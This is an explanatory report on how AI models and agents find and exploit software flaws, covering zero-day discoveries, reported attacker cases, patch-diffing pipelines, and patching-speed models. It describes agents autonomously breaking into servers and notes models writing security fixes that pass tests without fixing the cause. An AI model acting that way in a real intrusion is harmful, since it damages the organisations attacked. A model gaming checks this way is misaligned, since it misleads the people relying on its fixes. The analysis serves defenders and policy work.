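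Zero Energy required more than that. No one had planted a route, so the models found novel attack paths by the definition used here, but that doesn't establish that they used zero-days. Zorz describes the models as devising new techniques, and a new technique can exploit an old flaw or abuse a feature that works as its maker intended. Because security updates were missing, the models may also have used newly patched flaws, which might not have worked on a company's fully updated machines. The router error was at least one misconfiguration they could exploit.

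*AgentCyberRange* provides a smaller example of agents going beyond what the designers had prepared, since its agents identified vulnerabilities that weren't part of the benchmark. Such flaws are new to the people who built the test but may have long been known to others, so the finding is only weak evidence that agents discover zero-days during an ordinary intrusion.

Martin reports that when models reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, they mostly got in by basic means. They therefore had little need for new techniques.

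The kind of weakness an agent uses therefore depends heavily on the network it attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra spent a median of 15 hours taking over a network that specialists had tried to secure. An attacker who can choose among thousands of companies would do better to spend that time looking for ones that have left a password in a file.

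## Can AI find flaws nobody knew of, and have attackers used them?

AI models have found thousands of software flaws that nobody had fixed, some of them in programs that experts had been checking for decades. The best models can also turn some of these flaws into working exploits. There is much less evidence that attackers are using AI this way. By late November 2026, Google and Amazon had each described one zero-day that attackers exploited, or prepared to exploit, with AI's help. Google caught one before a planned mass attack. The other gave suspected China-linked hackers control of a university's server. Ordinary weaknesses mattered in both cases. The exploit Google caught worked only for someone who already had a valid password, and the university's software did not require a login by default.

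### Flaws that survived decades of checking

In an early case from late 2024, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a zero-day. In CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*, Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, calls this "the watershed moment" because it proved that AI could find such flaws.

The scale of these discoveries grew in April 2026, when Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. The team gave the model a program's source code on a system cut off from the internet and asked it to look for flaws. In almost every case, it then worked without human help.

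The oldest flaw they describe had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used it to crash machines over a network. Another was in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service relies on. It began as a mistake in code from 2003 and became a security flaw in 2010, when developers reorganised the code around it. Human reviewers and automated tests had missed it ever since, although FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world.

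Unlike a high score on a benchmark of published flaws, these discoveries can't have come from memory, because nobody had written about the flaws.

The search was also well within the means of a successful criminal group. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but the total is the fairer figure because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

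The user didn't need much skill either. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to find a flaw that would let them run code on someone else's machine, and had a working exploit by morning. Anthropic hadn't specifically trained the model to do this. The ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so other companies' models will probably acquire it as they improve.

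If that happens, a skill that used to be scarce will become widely available. A single flaw in a popular program can expose everyone who runs it, including organisations that have installed every update and protected every account. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but they warn that "the transitional period may be tumultuous".

### From finding a flaw to using it

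To use a new flaw, an attacker also has to build an exploit and make it work on a target that someone may be defending. The evidence gets weaker at each step.

Mythos Preview builds exploits far better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues tested both models on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 when the team repeated the experiment. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws in the next version of Firefox, and the exploits only had to work in a stand-alone copy of the engine. Breaking into an up-to-date browser would have been harder.

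Another of Anthropic's tests shows how few flaws lead to full control of a program. A model had one try at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and Anthropic graded the worst crash it caused on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, a handful at the next two, and ten at the top level, where it gained full control over what the program did next. Those ten were fewer than 2% of its crashes, though more tries might have raised the share. Opus 4.6 never got past the third level.

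Individual flaws varied just as much, and not every one gives an attacker a way into a network. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that gave full control of a FreeBSD file server to someone without a login. It also found a flaw in the kind of software cloud companies use to keep customers' virtual machines apart on a shared computer. An attacker could easily use that flaw to crash the shared computer, but the model couldn't build an exploit that took it over.

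The model usually had the source code, and neither these tests nor AISI's Zero Energy range included human defenders. There is still no well-documented case of AI finding a zero-day and then using it against an organisation known to be well defended.

### How many of the discoveries are real?

Anthropic initially gave only selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before others had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first month, the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus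 4.6.

Outsiders can't check most of the partners' totals. But Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes a running count on a dashboard, so outsiders can follow those flaws from discovery to repair. Coopersmith (2026) recorded some of the May figures in a post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

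| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Human reviewers checked | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Reviewers confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Anthropic or its partners reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The rows don't form a simple sequence. In May, the reviewers' figures covered only flaws the model had rated high or critical. In both months, Anthropic sent some reports straight to maintainers without an independent check. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had been sent this way.

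The count of possible flaws is the largest number but the least informative. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a possible flaw as any distinct crash or suspicion that the model produced. Even the 6,009 confirmed flaws include some that other people had already reported and some that maintainers don't intend to fix. The 94.2% figure also can't be applied to unchecked findings, because Anthropic prioritises the ones that look most serious.

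The model's severity ratings are more doubtful than its claims that the flaws are real. In April, human reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. By May, 1,587 flaws that the model had rated high or critical had proved real, but reviewers had confirmed that rating for only 1,094 of them (69%). Maintainers were more sceptical than the reviewers. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers may know that an attacker can't reach the faulty code in normal use, which a model examining one part of a program could miss.

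Garrity, who works for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's records were inconsistent. After an update around the end of August, the dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws, while the detailed ledger behind it showed 202. The ledger also contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings were duplicates, so at least part of this criticism was fair. Security expert Bruce Schneier had earlier called something about the data "fishy" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and objected to Anthropic withholding details.

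The fixes are harder to dispute than the ratings, because a maintainer had to write each one. Public vulnerability records list flaws the programme found in Linux, OpenSSL and PostgreSQL, which much other software depends on. Even 202 fixes, the lower of the two earlier counts, would be a lot for one programme in its first five months.

Schneier also disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, Anthropic deserves less credit, but the danger from new flaws is greater, because attackers can already get other models.

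### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Between May and November, the number of flaws reported to maintainers rose by 3,491, while the number fixed rose by 532, though the fixed share of reported flaws doubled from 6% to 12%. The count leaves out some fixes that maintainers released without an announcement. Other fixes were not yet finished, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw's details become public.

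The bottleneck is the human work of disclosing and fixing flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. By November, outside firms had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than they had passed on to maintainers. Some of those were duplicates or already known, but according to the dashboard, many confirmed flaws were still waiting because of limited capacity. Anthropic has since said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them.

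Any unfixed flaw in this backlog is still a zero-day for anyone else who finds it. Other people do find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. An attacker with a similar model could also find flaws in the backlog and tell nobody. Publishing a fix ends that risk for those who install it, but attackers can study the fix to work out the flaw and exploit it before others install it.

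Attackers never exploit most flaws. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that Google had seen attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. Attackers need only a few good flaws, and many of the rest are too awkward to use or are in software that isn't worth attacking. A tenfold increase in discoveries could therefore produce a much smaller increase in attacks.

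### The exploit Google caught in May

On 11 May 2026, Google disclosed an AI-assisted zero-day exploit for a popular open-source tool that administrators use to manage systems through a web browser. The exploit let an attacker get past two-factor login.

Corsummit (2026) and Private DevOps (2026) report that the exploit worked only with valid credentials, so the attacker still needed the password. Corsummit describes the flaw as a logic error in which the program had a fixed assumption about what it could trust. Such errors don't make a program crash, so automated tests that look for crashes tend to miss them, but a model that can follow what the code is supposed to do may notice them.

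The attackers were a criminal group with a record of mass attacks, and they planned another. Google warned the tool's maker, which issued a fix before the campaign began. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the attackers also made errors that probably interfered with their use of the exploit. It is therefore hard to know how much damage Google prevented.

Google recognised AI's involvement from traces in the code, including textbook-style formatting, unusually thorough explanatory notes and a made-up severity score. According to CyberScoop, Google was confident that the group hadn't used Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Mythos, so the attackers apparently managed without Mythos, the model that had prompted the most concern.

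Accounts differ on whether AI also discovered the flaw. SiliconANGLE reports that Google had high confidence that a model helped find the flaw and build the exploit. CyberScoop, which interviewed Hultquist, writes that Google had yet to determine whether AI found the flaw. There is good evidence that AI helped build the exploit, but it is less certain that AI found the flaw.

### Agents in a medical-imaging server

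The case Amazon described in November 2026 is better evidence that AI agents can find unknown flaws, because investigators could read the agents' records. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers used Cairn, an open-source agentic attack framework, against MONAI Label, server software that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models.

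The operator told the agents which targets to gain control of, and the agents chose the methods. They found that MONAI Label didn't properly check where it stored uploaded files, so an outsider could write files elsewhere on the server. This class of flaw is decades old, but nobody had reported this example of it. IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026) explains that Amazon was highly confident that the flaw was a zero-day because it found no earlier fix, bug report, advisory or database entry. This evidence doesn't rule out that someone knew about the flaw privately.

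The agents needed about 11 minutes to go from mapping the program's interface to writing files on the server. They gained full control only in a later session, so the widely quoted 11 minutes covers only finding the flaw and first using it. The operation lasted about 48 hours in September and targeted universities in East Asia outside mainland China. Amazon confirmed that the agents took over one server. It believes they broke into a second university's network the same way, but hasn't confirmed it.

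MONAI Label's login is off by default, so anyone who could reach a server left that way over the network could use the flaw without an account. If the university had required a login or blocked outside access, these agents would have needed another way in before they could use the flaw. Even without the flaw, an open server would have let outsiders use the program, but the flaw also let them take over the machine it ran on.

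The maintainers added a fix for the flaw to the public source code on 19 October, but by 21 November they still hadn't released an installable version that included it. Attackers could therefore study the fix before most users could easily apply it, which puts the flaw somewhere between a zero-day and a newly patched flaw. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* that CISA has since added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Until a fixed release arrives, users can defend themselves by switching on the login and keeping strangers from reaching the server. These ordinary precautions would also have helped in September.

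MONAI Label is probably an easier target than OpenBSD or FFmpeg. Its latest release was in 2024, and far fewer people have reason to look for flaws in it. Many organisations run specialised programs like this. Attackers may never have thought any one of them worth a week of an expert's time, but 11 minutes per program is easier to justify.

### What the two cases have in common

The two-factor exploit also needed a working password, and outsiders could reach the MONAI Label flaw because there was no login. A well-run organisation could have protected itself against either attack without knowing that the flaw existed.

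The ordinary weakness played a different part in each case, though, and defending against it would have had a different effect. Two-factor login is the standard protection against stolen passwords, and the exploit Google caught removed that protection. When the exploit appeared, a password stolen months earlier could have become dangerous even to a company that had followed the usual advice. In the MONAI Label case, the lack of a login exposed the new flaw, and requiring one would have kept out anyone without an account.

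Both targets were also open-source programs used through a web interface. Their flaws were errors of logic or missing checks, whereas most of those that Carlini and colleagues describe are mistakes in handling memory. Test results on memory flaws may therefore be a poor guide to which zero-days criminals will find first.

A missing login can itself be a new software flaw if the product's developers forgot to require one. This happens in AI software, where many new products have appeared quickly. According to Markovic, researchers disclosed 212 vulnerabilities in programs for running AI models in the first eight months of 2026. Nearly a quarter came from interfaces that required no login or from flaws that let an outsider send requests through the server.

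#### Two cases are very few

Suppose that a fraction *p* of all zero-day attacks involving AI depend on a commodity weakness. If the two known cases were a random sample, the chance that both depend on one would be *p*². If *p* were only 50%, that chance would still be 25%, so the two cases could easily share this feature even if half of all such attacks lacked it. The chance would fall below one in 20 only if *p* were below about 22%.

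They are not a random sample either. Amazon noticed the hackers in the MONAI Label case, like the firewall attacker, because of their carelessness. The hackers had left their own control panel on the internet without a password.

Attackers could have exploited some of the new flaws Anthropic found without relying on a known weakness. The FreeBSD exploit required no password, only a connection to the file-sharing service. Another flaw, in a security library called wolfSSL that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. A fake bank site could then have fooled customers even if they had strong passwords and fully updated computers. Human attackers have used such flaws on a large scale, as in the 2025 campaign against Oracle's E-Business Suite.

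The pattern may therefore have more to do with the attackers than with the flaws. Easy targets tend to have other weaknesses that attackers can use, but an intelligence service that wants one particular company's secrets has more reason to pay for an exploit that works even if the company is careful.

### Did zero-day attacks rise in 2026?

Attackers are exploiting more zero-days, as we would expect if AI were already giving them many new flaws, but so far the increase comes mainly from one month. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025 (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*).

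The August figure comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September. In the same data, the average for the first eight months of 2026 was 11 a month, or about 88 in total. Without August's 22, the other seven months average

(88 − 22) / 7 ≈ 9.4,

which is only slightly above the 2025 rate. August could be the start of a surge or just an unusual month. Annual totals also moved around before agents could do much of this work. Google Cloud gives 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. At 11 a month, 2026 would end with about 132, clearly more than in any of those years.

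Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation to the rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (Greig, 2026, *Google*). They think attackers may find it easier to have AI study published fixes than to search for unknown flaws.

The totals broadly support this, but the gap is modest. Google recorded 127 newly disclosed and exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, a rise from about 10.6 a month to 17.6. If these totals include all the zero-days, about three of the seven extra flaws a month were zero-days, and the other four were first exploited after disclosure. The second group grew much faster in percentage terms because it started from fewer than three a month. The totals leave out attacks through flaws disclosed in earlier years, so they can't show how often attackers used old flaws.

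#### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Google doesn't say what share of exploited zero-days involved AI. The two known cases don't help to explain what happened in August, because Google caught the two-factor exploit in May and the agents attacked MONAI Label in September.

At the 2025 rate, there would have been about 64 exploited zero-days in the first eight months of 2026 instead of 88. If AI caused all of the increase and played no part in the rest, it would account for 24 of the 88, or 27%. The true share could be close to zero, because better detection or a few busy groups could also explain the increase. It could also be higher than 27% if attackers used AI to find flaws they would otherwise have found by hand, since those flaws would not add to the total.

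AI's influence is easier to see in the flaws that researchers disclose. According to Markovic, half of the vulnerabilities that Google identified as probably found by AI could let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google thinks this is largely because researchers tend to point their agents at important software. The comparison is incomplete, because vulnerability records have no standard label for AI discoveries, and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without publishing a record.

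#### Attacks that nobody has linked to AI

Google warns that its count may change as past incidents come to light. Even when investigators find a zero-day, they often can't tell who used it. SecurityWeek's *Google* reports that fewer than half of the 90 from 2025 had been tied to a known attacker. Of those, most were tied to spyware vendors and China. It is usually even harder to tell which tools the attacker used to find the flaw.

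Hultquist told CyberScoop that the May exploit was "probably the tip of the iceberg" and that several other AI-developed zero-days were probably already in use. His guess is informed by seeing many attacks, but Google hasn't published evidence for a particular number. The clues that AI had developed the May exploit, the invented severity score and the over-explained code, would also be easy to remove. Without them, Google might have recorded it as a zero-day built by people.

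## What happens when AI attacks flaws that have just been patched?

When a software maker fixes a flaw, attackers can study the fix to get a good idea of what was wrong, and every machine without the fix is still vulnerable. AI can now study fixes quickly and cheaply. In November 2026 Google disclosed the first system it had seen attackers use to turn fixes into attacks without a person directing each step, though nobody has published a count of its victims. Attackers often start using a flaw within days of its disclosure, while organisations take weeks to install fixes, and AI is adding to the number of fixes they have to install.

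### Why a fix helps attackers

To repair a flaw, a software maker changes the faulty part of the program and sends the new version to its customers. The maker usually also publishes an advisory, a notice that names the product and rates the flaw's severity, so customers know what to update first. Even if the advisory leaves out details, attackers can get the new version and compare it with the old one, which narrows their search from the whole program to the places that changed.

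Google thinks attackers may prefer patched flaws to zero-days because the material to study is finite, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026). A fix also proves that there was a flaw to find. The benchmark results are consistent with this, since agents exploited far more flaws when they had a description.

Newly patched flaws therefore fall between commodity weaknesses and zero-days. Defenders have a fix, as they do for commodity weaknesses, but may have had it for only a few hours. The exploit may also be new, as with a zero-day, so security tools may not recognise it.

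Anyday Security's *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) gives some idea of how often AI's exploits for patched flaws are new. (A PoC, or proof of concept, is a demonstration exploit.) The company gave GLM-5.3, an open model, hundreds of patched flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux, with only the advisory and the fix for each. The model got at least as far as a repeatable crash on more than 200 of them. Of the flaws for which it built a working exploit, 80% had no published exploit. The median cost was about $25.

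Anyday offers these exploits to defenders for testing their systems, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The figure of 200 also includes crashes that may never lead to control of a machine. But the finding undermines the common practice among security teams of putting off a fix when nobody has published an exploit for the flaw. Waiting made sense when writing an exploit took an expert weeks, but it is much riskier if anyone with an open model and $25 has a fair chance of producing one privately.

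### exploit_agent

Google disclosed exploit_agent on 16 November 2026. The system automated the steps from noticing a fix in a popular web application to trying an exploit on machines without the fix.

Google's researchers found exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. Exposed machines also led to the discovery of the firewall attacker and the hackers behind the MONAI Label case. The system was connected to several AI models, some commercial and some running locally. Stolen data on the server suggested that the victims were French websites in media, entertainment and education. Otto reports that Google attributes the operation to Russian speakers because of comments in the code, but hasn't named a group or a state.

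There is strong evidence that exploit_agent existed and was ready to use, but much less about how well it worked. According to Matthews, Google didn't disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked with it. The stolen data shows that the operator broke into something, but some or all of it may have come from weak logins, because the server also held password-guessing tools. Markovic reports that a comment in a configuration file called the system a "pilot", which suggests a trial.

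Another tool on the server removed backdoors that rival attackers had planted, so the operator evidently expected to find other intruders on the same websites. A site that several groups have broken into is probably badly maintained. Some of these victims may therefore have been months behind on their updates, and the speed of exploit_agent would have made little difference to them.

Sources also disagree about how much of the attack was automatic. Otto describes it as run by AI at every stage, but quotes Google as saying only that attackers had used such tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". An intrusion has other stages, such as choosing whom to attack and deciding what to steal. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that Google expects simple attacks with little or no human involvement within three months, and complex ones within six. If that report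 is accurate, Google doesn't think exploit_agent has already removed people from the whole operation.

The change was quick even on the narrower reading. SiliconANGLE notes that as of September, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets.

### Most of the exploits fail

Defenders now face a flood of what Google, quoted by Markovic, calls "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't". Most of the hundreds of purported exploits that followed October's two PHP fixes were of this kind. Checking whether each one is real takes up defenders' time.

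A high failure rate protects defenders less than it might seem to, because one working exploit is enough and other attackers can copy it. Suppose 300 people each publish an exploit with a 1% chance of working. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one works would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The true figure would be lower because people using the same model tend to get the same mistakes. Failed attempts also take little effort when an attacker's software writes and tries exploits by itself, though they leave traces that defenders can detect.

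### How long do defenders have?

In late August 2026, attackers combined two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software and exploited them as zero-days. Once the flaws were public, the security company Huntress and other researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day, SiliconANGLE reports. Four days after disclosure, a campaign tracked by GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, hit hundreds of organisations. Investigators believe the attackers used language models to build their exploits. In one network, the intruders gained administrator control within minutes.

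An organisation that fixed both flaws within three days would have escaped the second wave of attacks, though perhaps not the first. The four-day gap is not a reliable guide to future attacks, because Huntress's test showed that the attackers could have had working exploits on the first day.

PaperCut's users had only slightly less time to patch than most. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026, whereas the median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to fix a flaw completely. The 71% covers only flaws that attackers exploit. They ignore most flaws, so an organisation that patches late will usually come to no harm, but it can't tell in advance which delays will be harmless.

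AI agents can't be the only reason for the short gap between disclosure and active exploitation. Google Cloud saw it fall from weeks to days in the second half of 2025, about a year before Google found attackers running a pipeline without human direction. Attackers using AI as an assistant may have contributed to that fall, but so may better-organised criminal groups.

### What a faster exploit costs

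A simple model shows how much an early exploit matters. Assume that organisations fix half of the remaining unpatched systems every 43 days. The number comes from Verizon's median, but the steady halving is an assumption. Call a day "exposed" if a working exploit exists and the system still lacks the fix. If the exploit arrives *t* days after the fix, and half the remaining systems get the fix every *h* days, the average number of exposed days per system is

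(*h* / ln 2) × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

The first part is the average time from the exploit's arrival until a still-unpatched system is patched, which is about 62 days when *h* is 43. The second part is the share of systems that are still unpatched when the exploit arrives.

| Exploit arrives | Half fixed every 43 days | Half fixed every 21.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 38 exposed days | 12 exposed days |
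| Day 1 | 61 exposed days | 30 exposed days |

Moving the exploit from day 30 to day 1 adds about 23 days of exposure per system to the original 38. Halving the 43-day patch time would more than offset this increase, reducing exposure to about 30 days. Cutting the patch time to about 27 days would be enough to bring exposure back to 38.

Fast exploits do the most to reduce the safety of organisations that patch reasonably promptly, which the average does not show. A company that installs every fix after a week has no exposed days if the exploit comes on day 30, but six if it comes on day 1. A company that takes a year goes from 335 exposed days to 364, a small increase relative to its existing exposure, and organisations that never patch were already unsafe.

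Real patching starts faster than the model predicts and then slows down much more. Verizon found 35% of cases still open after 28 days, while the model predicts 64%. The model predicts that only 0.3% of systems remain unpatched after a year, but Verizon expects about 9% of cases to stay open indefinitely. Organisations fix the easy machines first, and the rest are harder to fix because some have been forgotten and others can't go offline. Some products also can't receive updates at all because their makers no longer support them, according to the NCSC, as quoted in *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* (Paganini, 2026).

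This long tail adds substantially to total exposure. If 9% of systems stay unpatched for a full year, they add at least 30 exposed days per system, averaged over all systems, whether the exploit arrives on day 1 or day 30. But exposure doesn't always lead to an attack, which also depends on how many attackers have the exploit and whether they can reach the machine.

### The patch wave

On 1 May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across every kind of software. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* explains that decades of insecure and outdated code have left many hidden flaws, and that AI could quickly uncover flaws that would once have taken years to find. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* calls these flaws "technical debt". Whitehouse expected a "forced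 correction", in which makers of both open-source and commercial software would have to fix them.

Much of the wave of patches comes from defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* describes software makers using AI to find and fix their own flaws, as in Project Glasswing.

Each of those fixes protects the people who install it but can endanger those who don't. Suppose the retailer's ordering software contains a flaw that has gone unnoticed for 15 years. The retailer is safe from it in practice until a researcher's AI agent finds the flaw and the maker releases a fix. A competent attacker can then work out the flaw from the fix, and an AI agent may need only hours to do so. The retailer is safer than before if it installs the fix that night, but if it waits two months, it spends that time exposed to attacks through a flaw that nobody was using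 before. AI that discovers new flaws can therefore increase attacks on known ones, even if no attacker ever uses AI to search for a zero-day.

Leaving flaws hidden would be worse than patching them if attackers were about to find them anyway, which is increasingly likely as capable models spread. The danger comes from the delay between releasing a fix and installing it.

The wave appears to have arrived. Greig reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. In October, Whitehouse (2026) wrote in the weekly newsletter *CTO at NCSC Summary* that "mature vendors" and their customers were benefiting from the forced correction, and pointed to Microsoft's patching of more than 1,400 flaws.

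Such a rise makes it harder for organisations to stay safe unless they patch faster. The average number of open flaws equals the rate at which new ones arrive multiplied by the average time each stays open. A company that faces ten new flaws a month and takes 62 days to patch each will have about 20 open on a typical day. If the number of new flaws rises to 20 a month and the company works at the same speed, it will have about 41 open. It would have to halve its patch time to get back to about 20.

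Patching work may not grow in proportion to the number of flaws, because an update that fixes hundreds takes about as long to install as one that fixes three. Most of the flaws will also never be exploited. Research that Whitehouse cited in September found that 3,769 of 253,912 catalogued flaws, or about 1.5%, were confirmed to have been exploited. But that data comes largely from years when writing an exploit took skilled labour. If exploits become much easier to write, attackers may start using flaws they would once have ignored.

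Exploitation of newly disclosed flaws also rose in 2026, consistent with the NCSC's warning, and Greig reports that attackers are getting better at using AI to study patches. The rise in fixes did not necessarily cause the rise in attacks, since attackers with better tools would probably have exploited more flaws even if disclosures had stayed level.

### Does AI speed up patching as well?

Defenders have the same technology, so AI could in principle shorten the delay as much as it shortens the attacker's work. There is good evidence that software makers are releasing fixes faster. For instance, Chrome is moving from a major version every four weeks to one every two weeks, according to CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2026), a daily bulletin from Austria's computer emergency response team.

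Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will also give makers less time to fix those flaws before it publishes them. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). Shorter deadlines should leave less time for someone else to find the same flaw and use it as a zero-day. But a maker that misses the deadline leaves its customers with a public flaw and no fix.

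A fast fix is of limited use if it is wrong. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complicated flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates. They often fixed only some of the faulty code, or added a check that passed the tests without dealing with the cause.

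An incomplete fix may be worse than a late one, since it shows attackers which part of the program is vulnerable while leaving a way in. However, the six flaws were unusually difficult, and both companies have since released stronger models, so the result is weak evidence about routine repairs. Mierczuk and colleagues still think AI can be useful for fixing flaws at scale if skilled engineers who know the code supervise it.

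Installing fixes is a separate job, done mostly by customers. Some of it is easy to automate. The NCSC recommends automatic updates where possible, and a policy of updating by default with exceptions for safety-critical systems. A bank's payment system is harder to update automatically, because the bank has to test that the update doesn't break anything and be able to reverse it if it does. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in August that faster patching could itself cause disruption if firms' testing and recovery can't adapt safely.

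This is one reason why AI may help attackers more than defenders here. An attacker can try an exploit on a hundred machines and need it to work on only one, but a defender whose update fails on one of those machines may shut down a hospital ward. The NCSC made a similar point in a post that Whitehouse shared later that month: "Defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can", although the agency thought they could still do a lot.

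The evidence so far on patch installation is discouraging, but it predates the patch wave. In Verizon's data, the median time to fix a flaw rose by 11 days in 2025. Under the model above, that increase alone adds about 16 days of exposure per system when the exploit arrives on day 1. AI tools may have sped up installation since then, but faster releases by Microsoft and Google aren't evidence of that, because customers still have to install each fix on all their machines after its release.

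## Which route does more damage?

Nobody has reliable totals for the damage done through known weaknesses or through new exploits. Some of the most expensive cyberattacks on record relied on stolen passwords or on a flaw that already had a patch, but a zero-day in widely used software can expose thousands of well-run organisations on the same day. Criminals who want money usually get a better return from known weaknesses, although AI is making new exploits cheaper.

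### Many small losses or a few large ones?

Suppose that attackers use commodity weaknesses to breach 1,000 organisations in a year, and each loses $200,000 on average, for a total of $200 million. Two zero-day campaigns in the same year would match that total only if they averaged $100 million of damage each, as much as 500 ordinary breaches. The table shows how the comparison in this invented example changes if agents increase one kind of attack.

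| What agents change | Damage through commodity weaknesses | Damage through zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 × $200,000 = $200 million | 2 × $100 million = $200 million |
| Twice as many commodity breaches | $400 million | $200 million |
| Twice as many zero-day campaigns | $200 million | $400 million |
| Twice as many commodity breaches, but each new victim loses only $20,000 | $220 million | $200 million |

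In the last row, agents reach 1,000 small firms that attackers used to ignore. The number of breaches doubles, but the damage rises by only a tenth. Agents would have to cause 5,000 of these small breaches to do as much harm as one more zero-day campaign.

The number of large campaigns also varies from year to year. If they occur independently at an average of two a year, about 14% of years will have none and 32% will have three or more. With the starting figures, commodity weaknesses would do more damage in 41% of years and zero-days in 32%, with a tie in the rest, even though their long-run averages are equal. One year's losses therefore can't show which route does more damage in the long run.

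Real losses are also poorly recorded. In the written parliamentary answer *NHS* (Ahmed, 2025), a British health minister said the government held no data on the total economic impact of cyber incidents on National Health Service (NHS) organisations, although the minister had estimates for well-known attacks. Comparisons based on published losses will therefore tend to miss small breaches.

### Did the worst attacks need new exploits?

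Official and court records show how attackers got in, or how their malware spread, in five famous cases, only one of which was a straightforward zero-day attack.

#### Two attacks after the same patch

On 12 May 2017, self-spreading ransomware called WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched on 14 March, according to CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017). That gave victims 59 days to install the fix, longer than the 43 days that the typical organisation in Verizon's data took in 2025.

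The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that every infected NHS organisation had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. Most of the infected devices ran a version that Microsoft still supported. The health service's IT body had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to patch. Managing their internet-facing firewalls better would have protected them even without the patch.

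The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) estimated that WannaCry cost the NHS £92 million. About £73 million of that was for IT work, and £19 million was for lost patient care. Both figures are rough, because nobody had systematically collected the costs. The department assumed, for example, that the attack disrupted 1% of care for one week. The estimate leaves out victims outside the NHS. The damage could have been worse if a researcher hadn't activated a kill switch on the evening of the attack.

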